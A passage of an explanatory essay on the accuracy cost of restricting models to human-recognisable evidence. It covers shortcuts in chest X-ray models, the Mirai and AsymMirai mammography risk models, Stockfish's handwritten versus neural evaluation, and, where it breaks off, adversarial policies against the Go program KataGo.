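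The drop may have occurred because published X-rays show unusually clear signs of COVID-19, whereas a patient with a positive laboratory test can have normal-looking lungs. To check this, the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of the disease. The score of the detector trained with these labels still fell from 0.973 to 0.74.

The researchers also replaced the left-right marker in one negative X-ray with the marker from a positive X-ray. The detector's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size usually caused a far smaller change. The reverse swap significantly lowered the detector's estimate for the positive X-ray. In another pair of images, where the saliency maps had not highlighted the markers, swapping the markers had no significant effect.

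Testing at another hospital can miss some shortcuts. Networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections, with an AUC of 0.949 or higher. If men made up more of the COVID-19 cases in both places, a detector could use sex as a clue in both, which would raise its score on the external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of disease account for only a minority of their detectors' performance. This is plausible, but they did not measure the share directly.

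### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that lets the air out. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show patients who already have a drain, which can be much easier to detect than the thin edge of the collapsed lung.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) describes a test of whether networks detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) partly from the drains used to treat it. The researchers trained networks on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, and tested them on 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 without. In one version, every patient with pneumothorax had a drain, and in another none did. Across four configurations, the AUC was 0.80 to 0.85 with drains and 0.70 to 0.77 without. On NIH images, it was 0.75 to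 0.81 with drains and 0.58 to 0.66 without. Patients who need a drain may have a different degree of lung collapse, which could explain some of the difference.

Unlike a hospital's metal token, a chest drain is a clue to a collapsed lung almost everywhere, because doctors in most hospitals treat the condition the same way. A model that detects drains could therefore do well at a new hospital and still be of little use. Zech and colleagues point out that it might miss a collapsed lung in an emergency department, where patients have not yet had a drain inserted. A test at another hospital may not reveal this problem, because it may not include untreated patients.

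Radiologists can easily see and name a drain, but they would not accept it as evidence of an untreated collapsed lung. A concept list limited to signs of the collapse itself would exclude the drain even if nobody had recognized it as a shortcut.

### Hiding everything outside the lungs

When shortcuts lie at the edges of an image, developers can try to direct the network towards the disease. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) compares a network trained with ordinary labels to one trained with annotations that also locate the disease, which is a mild constraint. The second network performed about as well as the first on most conditions at the original hospital, and better on outside data.

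A simpler method is to black out everything except the relevant region. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, tested this on 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, a collection from a hospital in Valencia. They trained the same type of network on five versions of the images. One version showed the whole X-ray. Two showed only the lungs, cut out along their exact outline or as a rectangle. The other two hid the lungs, using the same two shapes.

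Hiding the lungs had surprisingly little effect. For fluid around the lungs, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.93 when training and test images had the same mask, even with the whole rectangle blacked out. For pneumonia, it was at least 0.74 with the rectangle hidden. A simple model using only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.72 for fluid and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the networks were getting considerably more information from what remained of the image.

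Some of that information could be legitimate. The exact outline leaves the heart visible, and fluid around the lungs can extend past the outline. But with the lungs hidden, a radiology resident examining a sample of the masked images recognized only 2 of the 35 conditions present, one of which was an enlarged heart. This was one reader and a small sample, but it suggests that the networks mostly used something other than evidence that people recognize.

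Sourget and colleagues also found that networks trained on whole images did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. For three conditions, showing only the area inside the exact lung outline brought the AUC close to 0.5 or below it. Part of this failure may come from unfamiliar input, so it doesn't prove that the networks ignored the lungs. An image with everything else blacked out is very different from the images they were trained on, and their internal features changed more when the surroundings were removed than when the lungs were.

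The researchers then tested the networks on NIH images. The table shows each network's AUC and how much AUC was lost by restricting it to the lungs.

| Condition | Whole image | Lung rectangle | Price | Exact lung outline | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airless lung tissue (atelectasis) | 0.59 | 0.60 | −0.01 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
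| Pneumonia | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.60 | −0.04 |

Masking usually made the networks less accurate at a new hospital, where the shortcut argument predicts it should help. But all the networks were tested on whole NIH images, so those trained on masked X-rays had to interpret areas that had always been black during training. A fair test would mask the NIH images in the same way. Until someone runs that test, these results are weak evidence against masking, and they don't support the claim that masking makes a model more reliable at other hospitals.

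### Shortcuts inside the visible region

The same study includes a case where masking seemed to work. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors look for it in the optic disc, the part of the retina where the nerve leaves the eye. On 1,345 eye photographs, networks had an AUC of 0.68 with the whole image and 0.78 with only the disc. With the disc hidden, they were close to guessing, at 0.58 or 0.44 depending on the mask. Judged by these figures alone, hiding everything but the disc improved performance and left the networks with the right evidence.

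Sourget and colleagues then slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images but not in the healthy ones. The AUC of the network that saw only the disc rose to 1, so the size of the visible area strongly affected its answers. To assess glaucoma, doctors compare the size of the "cup", a pale hollow in the disc, with the size of the whole disc. Disc size alone does not indicate glaucoma, and it varies between populations. Because the mask followed the edge of the disc, it made this misleading feature especially easy to measure.

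On photographs from another collection, the network trained on whole images had an AUC of 0.65, and the one trained only on discs had an AUC of 0.53. Restricting training to discs, which had appeared to raise the AUC by 0.10, lowered it by 0.12 here, though this test also used unmasked photographs.

A mask limits which parts of an image a network can use, but not which features it uses there. Many shortcuts in chest X-rays are inside any reasonable mask. A drain can cross the lung, and a pacemaker may overlap the area around the heart. Sourget and colleagues found a network using a pacemaker as evidence of an enlarged heart. Differences in image processing affect every pixel. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that contrast and sharpness could distinguish positive from negative images in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 dataset, but not in three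 datasets that medical professionals had curated. Blacking out the edges of a COVIDx image would not change the contrast of the lungs.

### Changing one finding at a time

A more precise method is to alter a single feature and leave the rest of the image alone. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents an image editor that changes a real chest X-ray according to a written instruction, such as to add pneumonia. A radiologist and a radiology resident judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For the six conditions the researchers kept, the requested finding appeared in 89% to 99% of cases.

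The researchers used these images to test existing diagnostic models. When they added one finding to X-rays that showed no disease, every model also raised its estimates for other conditions. Even for Ark+, the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the estimate for every condition by 20 to 58 percentile points. The models appear to have learned that sick patients tend to have several conditions at once, and so to treat signs of one disease as evidence of others.

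The editor often enlarged the heart when asked for a different condition (in 35% to 50% of images for most conditions), so a model that then reported an enlarged heart might have been right. This would not explain why adding a lung mass also raised the predictions for hernia, for example.

Cooke and colleagues then trained a new network on a mixture of real NIH X-rays and edited copies. Like the soft constraints that Wang and colleagues tested on birds, this method lets a model use the whole image but discourages certain ways of using it. The table compares the new network with an existing network trained only on real NIH images.

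| Finding | NIH, real images only | NIH, with edited images | PadChest, real images only | PadChest, with edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

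AUC improved for all six findings on NIH images and for five on PadChest. Removing shortcuts may not explain the whole gain. The editor's image generator was trained on another large collection of X-rays, so the edited copies also added outside information about what each disease looks like. Ark+, which was trained on many more real images, did better than the new network on five of the six findings in PadChest. Its training data may have included PadChest images, so this is not clear evidence that more data works better than editing.

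The edits also introduced a new shortcut. Each edited image had only one added finding, and the network learned to underestimate a second disease when one was already present. That could be a serious mistake for a patient with both pneumonia and fluid around the lungs.

### Recorded race: a real signal that people cannot see

So far, the evidence mostly favours limiting what a model can use, if someone can find a constraint that works. But there is also good evidence that medical images contain real information invisible to experts. In 2022, the radiologist Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that networks could predict patients' recorded race from medical images in which experts could not see it. A model limited to what experts see would lose this information, which supports a premise of the lost-signal argument.

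Even if a pattern in an X-ray reliably predicts recorded race, a diagnostic model should not necessarily use it. Recorded race may be related to disease through income, access to care and the choice of hospital, and these relationships differ from place to place. The pattern can therefore be a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. In the terms of the first section, the same pattern can belong to U for one question and to S for another.

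The signal could be unsuitable even if its relationship with a disease were the same everywhere. Suppose two patients have identical lungs, but a model gives one a higher pneumonia score because that patient's racial group has more pneumonia. This might raise the model's AUC. But a doctor who takes the score as a description of the lungs and then adjusts for the patient's background would count the background twice. The price of legibility measures only accuracy, so it would still include any accuracy lost by removing this signal.

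Inspection offers little protection because people cannot tell whether a model is using a signal they cannot see. Statistical tests are an alternative but are still crude. In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) applied 13 tests to the internal features of networks that had processed chest X-rays. On one dataset, 6 or 7 tests gave a positive result for race, and on another, 5 did. Three of the 13 always give a positive result, even on random data. Without them, the counts fall to 3 or 4 out of 10 on the first dataset and 2 out of 10 on the second. Detecting race in a network's features does not show that its diagnoses depend on race.

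Excluding hidden signals does not always make a model fairer, either. The knee-pain network used features its developers could not identify, and its score accounted for much more of the racial gap in pain than the radiologists' grade did.

### The narrowed windpipe: evidence that people forgot to list

The saber-sheath trachea from the first section, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues found their model using in 2022, is a different case because radiologists already know about this narrowed windpipe and can see it. If a clinician's list omitted it, a model restricted to that list would still lose accuracy.

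Comparing a feature-list model with an unconstrained one cannot separate these two kinds of loss. Researchers would have to find out what the unconstrained model uses and show it to clinicians. If the clinicians recognize the feature, as they would the narrowed windpipe, adding it to the list recovers the lost accuracy. If they can't see it even when shown where to look, as with recorded race, a longer list will not help, and people have to decide whether to rely on a signal they cannot check.

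Lengthening the list takes more of experts' time. Wang and colleagues, who include Jabbour, point out that a disease may have so many relevant signs that labelling all of them is unrealistic, even when all of them are known. A constrained model may therefore lose some accuracy because experts don't have time to label every known sign.

Masks can leave out known evidence in the same way. The windpipe runs down the middle of the chest, so a mask that follows the exact outline of the lungs would hide the windpipe.

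## Mammograms: predicting cancer risk from left-right differences alone

The masked chest X-rays were an unsatisfying test of restricting a model's evidence, because networks trained on masked images were tested on whole ones. Two breast cancer models are more closely matched. Mirai predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer up to five years ahead from her mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. AsymMirai reuses Mirai's image layers but computes risk only from local differences between the left and right breast. Researchers judge both models by which women later develop cancer, rather than by agreement with radiologists.

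### How Mirai computes a risk

Yala, Mikhael and colleagues (2021), in *Toward robust mammography-based models for breast cancer risk*, trained Mirai on 210,819 examinations of 56,786 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. A standard examination has four images, one of each breast from above and one of each at an angle from the side. Mirai processes them in four steps:

1. An image network turns each view separately into a list of numbers.
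2. A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, combines the four lists, taking into account which view each came from.
3. Another module uses the result to estimate the risk factors that doctors normally ask about, such as age, weight and hormonal history. If the hospital has recorded these, Mirai uses the recorded values instead.
4. The last layer combines the image information with the risk factors and predicts risk for each of the next five years. Its design ensures that a woman's risk within five years is never lower than her risk within two.

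Yala and colleagues also removed one shortcut they knew about. Without a countermeasure, a classifier could use Mirai's risk predictions to identify which of two scanner models had taken a mammogram, with an AUC of 0.76. They added a training objective that discouraged Mirai from encoding the scanner, and the AUC fell to 0.50.

### The mirroring test and AsymMirai

In 2024, Jon Donnelly of Duke University and several colleagues, including Cynthia Rudin, published a study of what Mirai relies on. They had applied Mirai to public datasets with images of only one breast. Mirai needs images of both, so they used mirror images for the missing breast, and every predicted risk was low. They then made mirrored versions of complete examinations. Mirai again consistently predicted low risk, even when the images contained lesions that needed medical action.

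This suggests that Mirai depends on differences between the two sides. But no real patient has perfectly symmetrical breasts, so Mirai may simply handle such unfamiliar images badly. AsymMirai provides a second test, because a model limited to left-right differences should come close to Mirai's performance if those differences matter as much as the mirroring test suggests. It works as follows:

1. Mirai's image network processes the four views, but AsymMirai keeps the features for each place in the image separate.
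2. For each viewing angle, AsymMirai measures how much the features of the left breast differ from those at the matching place in the right breast.
3. It finds the window with the largest difference. Each window covers a twenty-fifth of the image.
4. It averages the largest differences from the two angles.

If D(w) is the left-right difference in window w, the score is

½ (max D(w) from above + max D(w) from the side).

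### The loss in ranked pairs

*Researchers Develop Deep Learning Model to Predict Breast Cancer*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that the study used 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 patients in an Emory University dataset. The AUC comparison uses a smaller group that was not in AsymMirai's training set.

| Cancer within | Patients | AsymMirai | Mirai | Price in AUC |
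|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16,314 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| 3 years | 8,408 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| 5 years | 5,419 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.05 |

When comparing a woman who develops cancer within five years with one who does not, Mirai gives the higher risk score to the woman who develops cancer about 71% of the time (an AUC of about 0.71), and AsymMirai does so about 66% of the time (0.66). Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so AsymMirai keeps about three-quarters of Mirai's advantage over chance. The difference between the models was significant at every prediction horizon in a test that accounts for both having scored the same women, although the confidence intervals of their AUCs overlap.

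The two models' scores had a correlation of about 0.7, so one score explains only about half of the variation in the other, and the models must score many individual women differently. The gap of five pairs is a net figure, and AsymMirai probably ranks some pairs correctly that Mirai gets wrong.

The true loss in performance could be greater than 0.05. Donnelly's team trained AsymMirai on other Emory patients, while Mirai was trained on patients in Boston, so AsymMirai had the advantage of familiar data. On the other hand, AsymMirai gives one score for all five horizons, while Mirai gives a separate prediction for each. Retraining Mirai on the Emory data would make the comparison fairer.

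The loss of accuracy also varied between groups. At five years, it was 0.07 for Black women (0.61 against Mirai's 0.68) and 0.04 for white women (0.70 against 0.74). Mirai was already less accurate for Black women, who made up only about 5% of its original training data, and the restriction appears to have widened the gap. For women under 50, the two models were almost equally accurate.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from leaving out evidence that doctors already recognize. Dense breast tissue is a known risk factor, but a model that uses only left-right differences will largely miss it if both breasts are equally dense. *Mammographic density adds accuracy to both the Tyrer-Cuzick and Gail breast cancer risk models* (2015) found that, in a British screening cohort, adding density raised the AUC of two questionnaire-based models from 0.57 to 0.61 and from 0.55 to 0.59. Giving AsymMirai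 a density reading might recover some accuracy without making it harder to understand.

### What doctors can see in return

AsymMirai can mark on the mammogram the two windows that produced its score, whereas a saliency map is an attempt to explain a prediction afterwards. Donnelly's team gives three examples of women who stayed free of cancer despite a moderate or high score. In one, a breast implant was missing from one of the images. In another, the breast was badly positioned, and in the third, the window was over harmless calcium deposits. A doctor who saw the window could discount each score.

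Mirai had correctly placed the woman with implants at low risk, in the 20th percentile, so the restriction seems to have caused the error that the window then revealed. But Mirai rated the other two women as high risk, in the 84th and 95th percentiles, without showing why. We cannot tell from these selected examples how often doctors would catch such errors, or how often they would dismiss a correct warning.

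In 549 patients, the window moved by no more than 40% of its own size from one screening to the next. Among the 183 of these patients with enough follow-up, AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.68 for all patients.

That figure is uncertain because only about 0.9% of the 549 patients, or five women, developed cancer. AUC averages over the women with cancer, so it would have fallen by about 0.08 if one of the five had ranked in the middle instead of near the top. The researchers also chose the 40% limit after seeing how accuracy changed with the limit in the same data. The 549 were a small part of the 10,001 patients with repeated screenings. Most of the 549 had breasts that changed little between examinations, which may make them easier for any model to rank, including Mirai.

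An unexplained score can also become more informative with repeated screening. *AI-Based Risk Scores From Screening Mammograms Predict Cancer Risk* (Gotkine and Sohrabi, 2026) reports that image-based scores rose over time in women who developed cancer and stayed stable in women who did not. Donnelly's team had tried using the consistency of Mirai's scores to identify more reliable predictions, but this did not work dependably.

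### A visible place but an unnamed difference

Radiologists can only partly interpret AsymMirai. They can see where the two breasts differ most, but the model measures that difference with features that Mirai's image network learned and nobody has named. The difference might be a faint mass, an uneven texture or a change in how firmly the machine compressed one breast. Radiologists use the word "asymmetry" for certain visible findings, and Donnelly's team warns that the model's measure is related to those findings but not equivalent to them.

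A model can instead compare the two breasts using named features. *A clinical model for identifying the short-term risk of breast cancer* (2017) started with breast density, age, body mass index, family history and hormone treatment, which together gave an AUC of 0.64. Adding left-right differences in calcifications, masses and density raised the AUC to 0.70, and a further adjustment raised it to 0.71. Because this model used left-right differences to predict risk, it also qualifies Donnelly's remark to RSNA that people had previously used them only to detect cancer.

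### Models limited to known risk factors

A much stricter constraint is to ignore the image and use only risk factors with established names. The Tyrer-Cuzick model does this by combining age, family history, hormonal factors and other patient information. Yala and colleagues compared this model, Mirai and the radiologists' assessments of the mammograms on 25,855 examinations from Massachusetts General Hospital.

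| Evidence used | AUC, 1 year | AUC, 2 years | AUC, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factors (Tyrer-Cuzick) | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Radiologists' assessment | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Mirai | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Using only the risk factors lowered the five-year AUC by 0.14, almost three times as much as AsymMirai's restriction did. In a separate analysis that left out cancers found within six months, Mirai flagged 41.5% of the examinations that preceded a cancer, while Tyrer-Cuzick flagged 22.9% with a similar rate of false alarms. The recorded risk factors added little once Mirai had the image. Mirai's five-year AUC was 0.76 whether it received those values or estimated them.

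The radiologists did better than Mirai at one year and much worse at five. Their assessments were meant to detect existing cancer, not to forecast long-term risk. Their one-year figure is also somewhat inflated, because a suspicious assessment leads to the tests that find the cancer.

The 0.14 gap overstates the value of features that people do not recognize, because Tyrer-Cuzick also leaves out everything a radiologist can see. The 2017 model with named image features scored 0.08 higher than Tyrer-Cuzick on the same women (0.71 against 0.63). That model predicted over a shorter period and in a different population, so we can't simply subtract 0.08 from 0.14, but named image features could plausibly close much of the gap.

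The gap was also smaller in an independent comparison. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* (2025), a review, cites a study by Arasu and colleagues in which Mirai had a five-year AUC of 0.67 and a clinical model that relies on risk factors had 0.61, a difference of 0.06.

### A cancer score with no breast in the image

A questionnaire-based model is less accurate, but it cannot pick up shortcuts from the image. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues, 2023) shows how little of the image a network needs to find one. Mammograms often carry view markers, labels giving the side and angle of the picture. The researchers erased the breast tissue, left only the markers, and trained a network to predict which women had cancer diagnosed within 12 months.

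Its AUC was 0.691 on examinations from an American hospital and 0.542 on British ones. In the American training data, 2.6% of images without markers came from examinations with cancer, compared with 1.2% of images with markers, so a missing marker was a useful clue. A rule that used only the absence of a marker would have an AUC of about 0.59 on the American test images, based on counts that also include examinations outside the screening test. This is lower than 0.691, so there were probably other clues. For example, the markers' appearance may have indicated the type of machine.

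Tsue and colleagues masked everything outside the breast in the training images of their later models, which removed no medical evidence. Another shortcut remained because their data included diagnostic examinations, which follow up a symptom or a suspicious finding. At the American hospital, cancer was about ten times as common in these as in routine screening. Training on screening examinations alone raised the AUC for American screening from 0.861 to 0.882, even though this discarded many examples of cancer.

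The result does not show that Mirai uses view markers, and predicting cancer within a year is a different task from predicting it within five. But diagnostic examinations had also affected Mirai's earlier evaluation at Emory. When Donnelly's team excluded those examinations, Mirai's five-year AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.71. Some of that drop may have come from removing cancers that were easy to see.

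AsymMirai's restriction should offer some protection against image shortcuts. Both breasts usually go through the same machine on the same day, so comparing them would tend to cancel out the scanner's contrast or texture. It would not cancel differences between left and right in labels or positioning. Donnelly's team left tests at other institutions to future work, so the 0.05 loss was measured only on familiar data, and nobody knows whether it would shrink or reverse at other institutions.

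### Image-based risk models in use

Unconstrained models have meanwhile reached the clinic. On 30 May 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) authorized software from Clairity that predicts five-year breast cancer risk, and created a new device category for it. Applied Radiology's *FDA Clears First AI Tool to Predict 5-Year Breast Cancer Risk* describes the tool as using subtle patterns that may be invisible to the human eye. Hall (2026), in *Mammography News*, reports that the FDA has since cleared Mammo Risk, which also works with three-dimensional mammograms.

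The evidence on how well such models transfer is mixed. A 2022 validation of Mirai, summarized in the Institut national du cancer's *Dépistage, diagnostic, pronostic*, found a concordance index of 0.75 to 0.84 at seven hospitals in five countries. This index extends AUC to cover all five years at once. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* (2024) found an index of only 0.63 in Mexican women, and 0.55 for those scanned on one make of scanner, though the 0.55 is very imprecise.

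*Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* (Rothwell, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested Mirai and three other image-based models on 112,621 British mammograms that radiologists had judged negative. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.72. The results don't identify the models by name, but one did significantly worse on Philips machines than on GE machines. The researchers excluded women with implants because none of the models could process their images, so these black-box models have trouble with implants too.

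Three of the four models were significantly better at predicting cancers that appeared before the next screening than those that appeared later. Rothwell and colleagues suggest that the models may be detecting subtle signs of disease that radiologists overlooked. If so, part of the models' advantage comes from evidence that people could recognize but missed, and a model restricted to named signs might recover that part.

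In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, Chung, Davis and colleagues (2026) used Mirai's one-year score to choose which women to offer immediate results at a US hospital that serves many poor and uninsured patients. Radiologists found six cancers among 100 high-scoring women who accepted and two among 858 lower-scoring women screened on the same days. The median wait for a completed follow-up examination was 1.3 hours, compared with about 36 days for high-scoring women screened on other days.

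Here the model only set the order of work, and radiologists still made every diagnosis, so an unexplained score did less harm than it might elsewhere. Chung and colleagues gave the radiologists no guidance about where to look, to avoid biasing their reading. A window like AsymMirai's could introduce that bias. Even without such guidance, radiologists called back 31% of the fast-tracked women for more tests, compared with 21.5% of high-scoring women on other days. Knowing that the model had flagged these women may have partly influenced the radiologists' decisions.

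## Chess engines: handwritten knowledge against learned evaluation

The restricted and unrestricted models in the medical studies often differed in their training data or test conditions as well as in the evidence they could use. Computer chess allows a closer comparison. For about three years, Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player, contained two ways of judging a position, a formula that experts had written from chess concepts and a neural network. The rest of the program was the same for both, and its developers compared them over tens of thousands of games.

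### How an engine chooses a move

A chess engine combines *search*, which works out which positions could arise, with *evaluation*, which estimates how good each of them is. The search assumes that both sides will play their best moves. Suppose White has two possible moves. After the first, Black can choose between positions worth +3 and −1 to White, and after the second, between positions worth +1 and +0.5. Black will pick the position worth less to White, so the first move is worth −1 and the second +0.5. The engine plays the second, even though the first could have led to the position worth +3.

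White has 20 possible moves at the start of a game, and there are usually more later, so the number of possible lines of play soon becomes unmanageable. The Stockfish project estimates in its FAQ that an engine examining every line could look only about 8 to 10 half-moves (moves by one side) ahead. Stockfish therefore drops most lines early and searches further along important ones, such as those with checks. In its deepest searches, it considers an average of about 1.5 moves per position. Most lines still stop before the game ends, so the engine has to rely on its evaluation of the positions it reaches.

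### The two evaluations

The older "classical" evaluation added up terms that chess players recognize, including material (the value of the pieces), mobility (how freely they can move), king safety, threats and control of space. Experts wrote a rule for each term, and developers tuned the rules by playing test games.

The Stockfish project added the network, called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), on 6 August 2020. It takes basic facts such as where each piece stands and outputs a single number. The developers trained it on the evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth, so it learned to estimate immediately what a short search would find. Most moves change the place of only one or two pieces, so the engine can update part of the network's calculation instead of repeating all of it. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

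The network has the same information about the board as a human player, unlike a model that relies on faint signals in an X-ray. But it can use combinations of piece positions that nobody has named or written a rule for. The classical evaluation could use only concepts that its programmers had thought of and managed to express in code.

Players could also learn from the classical evaluation. A participant in the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023) explains that the classical evaluation gave separate scores for terms such as passed pawns and space. Comparing these scores with the network's evaluation could help a player find patterns, and the participant says that many grandmasters found this useful. But a readable evaluation only partly explains why the engine chooses a move, because the choice also depends on a search through millions of positions.

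### Elo ratings and the size of the gap

Chess strength is usually measured in Elo points. If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, and a lead of 250 gives 0.81. Because the two versions of Stockfish played each other, neither has an error rate of its own, and the price of legibility here is the Elo gap between them.

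| Comparison | Elo gap | Expected score of the stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Network against classical, August 2020, one processor thread | 92.8 | 0.63 |
| Network against classical, August 2020, eight threads and more time | 89.5 | 0.63 |
| Network against classical, as later documented | about 250 | 0.81 |
| With and without the leftover classical code, 2023 | about 2 | 0.503 |

In the first of these matches, the version with the network won 24,193 games, drew 27,264 and lost 8,543, for a score of 0.630, as the formula predicts for a lead of 92.8 points. In the second match, it won 12,756 games, drew 24,567 and lost 2,677. It won 4.8 games for each loss, compared with 2.8 in the first match, but the Elo gap was slightly smaller because a larger share of the games were drawn. An Elo gap therefore depends partly on how often games are drawn, which depends on the openings, the hardware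 and the time allowed.

Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that Stockfish with the network gained more than 100 Elo points over the previous release, Stockfish 11, which he equates with about two years of normal progress. An earlier 600-game tournament on Chess.com found almost no difference between the two. Stockfish with the network scored 50%, and Stockfish 11 finished three points behind. If each pair among the tournament's three engines met 200 times, a 100-point Elo lead should have given the network about 56 more wins than losses against Stockfish 11. Chance is unlikely to explain the discrepancy. The tournament used an earlier network, and its conditions may also have produced more draws.

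The later figure comes from Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*, a documentation page that also compares the two evaluations. According to the page, the classical evaluation was about 250 points weaker by the time developers removed it in 2023. The forum participant who valued the classical evaluation's readable scores put the gap at roughly 200.

### What the 250-point gap compares

Much of the growth from about 100 to 250 points came after work on the classical evaluation had stopped. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation*, the note accompanying the change, says that developers had kept the classical code "in frozen form" since Stockfish 12, the first release with the network. The 250-point figure therefore compares a 2020 formula with a network that had three more years of improvement. The 2020 figure has the opposite problem, because it compares a formula that experts had refined for years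 with a network that was new to the program.

Nobody knows how much better the classical evaluation would be if work on it had continued. At the pace Copeland describes, three more years would have added about 150 points, which is how much the gap grew. But that pace was for the whole engine, and some of the earlier progress must have come from better search. Later search improvements were available to both evaluations. Developers also had reason to tune the search to suit the network, which may have put the classical evaluation at a further disadvantage.

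The two evaluations also differed in capacity and in how developers tuned them. A network can fit many numbers to millions of positions at once, whereas people had to invent each classical rule and test it in games. A large network that received only the named concepts would be a closer equivalent of a concept bottleneck. If it came within 50 points of NNUE, most of the 250-point gap would be due to capacity and tuning, not to missing concepts. The developers had hoped to use the classical code to supply extra inputs for the network, but according to the removal note, this "did not materialize". That suggests explicit information about king safety added little to the network's play, but it doesn't show how well a network could play using only such concepts.

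Giving both versions equal time in the matches favoured the classical evaluation, because Stockfish typically examines only about half as many positions per second with the network and so searches less deeply. The network's lead would probably be larger if both versions examined the same number of positions.

The network also depended partly on human knowledge. Its training targets came from searches that needed their own evaluation, and for the earliest networks this may well have been the classical formula that they later beat.

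These differences make the 2020 figure of 90 to 100 points the better estimate of how much the restriction weakened engines at a given time, because both evaluations were in active use then. The figure still does not separate the effect of missing concepts from that of missing capacity.

### What the handwritten code still contributed

For a while, Stockfish did better with both evaluations than with the network alone. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, a patch in August 2020 used the network only when material was fairly balanced and the classical formula otherwise. This gained about 20 Elo points and made the engine up to 10% faster.

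By 2023, the classical code made up about a quarter of the program but was used only in positions where a difference in material had nearly decided the game. Removing it lowered the program's Elo rating by 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 points in three tests of 100,000 games each. In the test with the largest drop, the version without the code lost 676 more games than it won.

According to the removal note, the classical formula helped because it was fast, and in these easy positions its speed outweighed its inaccuracies. The 2 points therefore don't measure the value of human chess knowledge. Stockfish 16.1, the first release without the formula, added a second network for easily decided positions, so a network evaluated these positions too.

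### A draw that the network missed

Average results over thousands of games can hide a mistake that any trained player would notice. Suppose White has a king, a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board, and Black has only a king. By the usual count, White is four points ahead. But a bishop always stays on squares of one colour. If the corner where the pawn would become a queen is the other colour, Black's king can sit there and White can never force it out, so the game is a draw. Players learn this early as the rule of the "wrong-coloured" rook pawn.

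Stockfish's *Use classical eval for Bishop vs Pawns*, a note attached to an earlier code change, reports that the network could not recognize draws in endings where one side had a bishop and pawns and the other had only pawns. Stockfish sometimes exchanged pieces in a better position and reached an ending it could not win. The developers switched the network off for these endings and used the handwritten evaluation instead.

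The restored rule was slightly better in endgame positions. It won 6,655 games and lost 6,497 in one reported test, and won 29,799 and lost 29,378 in another, gains of only about 1.7 and 0.9 Elo points. Using a legible rule apparently improved play in this small class of positions, but these positions affect so few results that a developer looking only at Elo could easily have missed the problem.

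The network's training may explain the mistake. A search of moderate depth can show that White keeps an extra bishop and pawn, but it may not go deep enough to show that White will never make progress. Training targets from such searches would then have scored many of these draws as winning for White.

Stockfish can also avoid the mistake without using a concept, by looking up the position in a *tablebase*, a database that stores the exact result of every position with few pieces. The largest tablebases Stockfish can use cover seven pieces and take up about 17 terabytes. Tablebases contain no errors, but they too add little to Stockfish's general playing strength.

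### Superhuman Go programs beaten by odd strategies

The network's mistakes in bishop endings were rare accidents. An opponent who knows about a weakness can cause mistakes on purpose, as *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed for the board game Go. Go players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and they capture a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it.

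To attack KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, the researchers trained another network by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The new network learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It therefore learned to exploit this one opponent rather than to play good Go in general.

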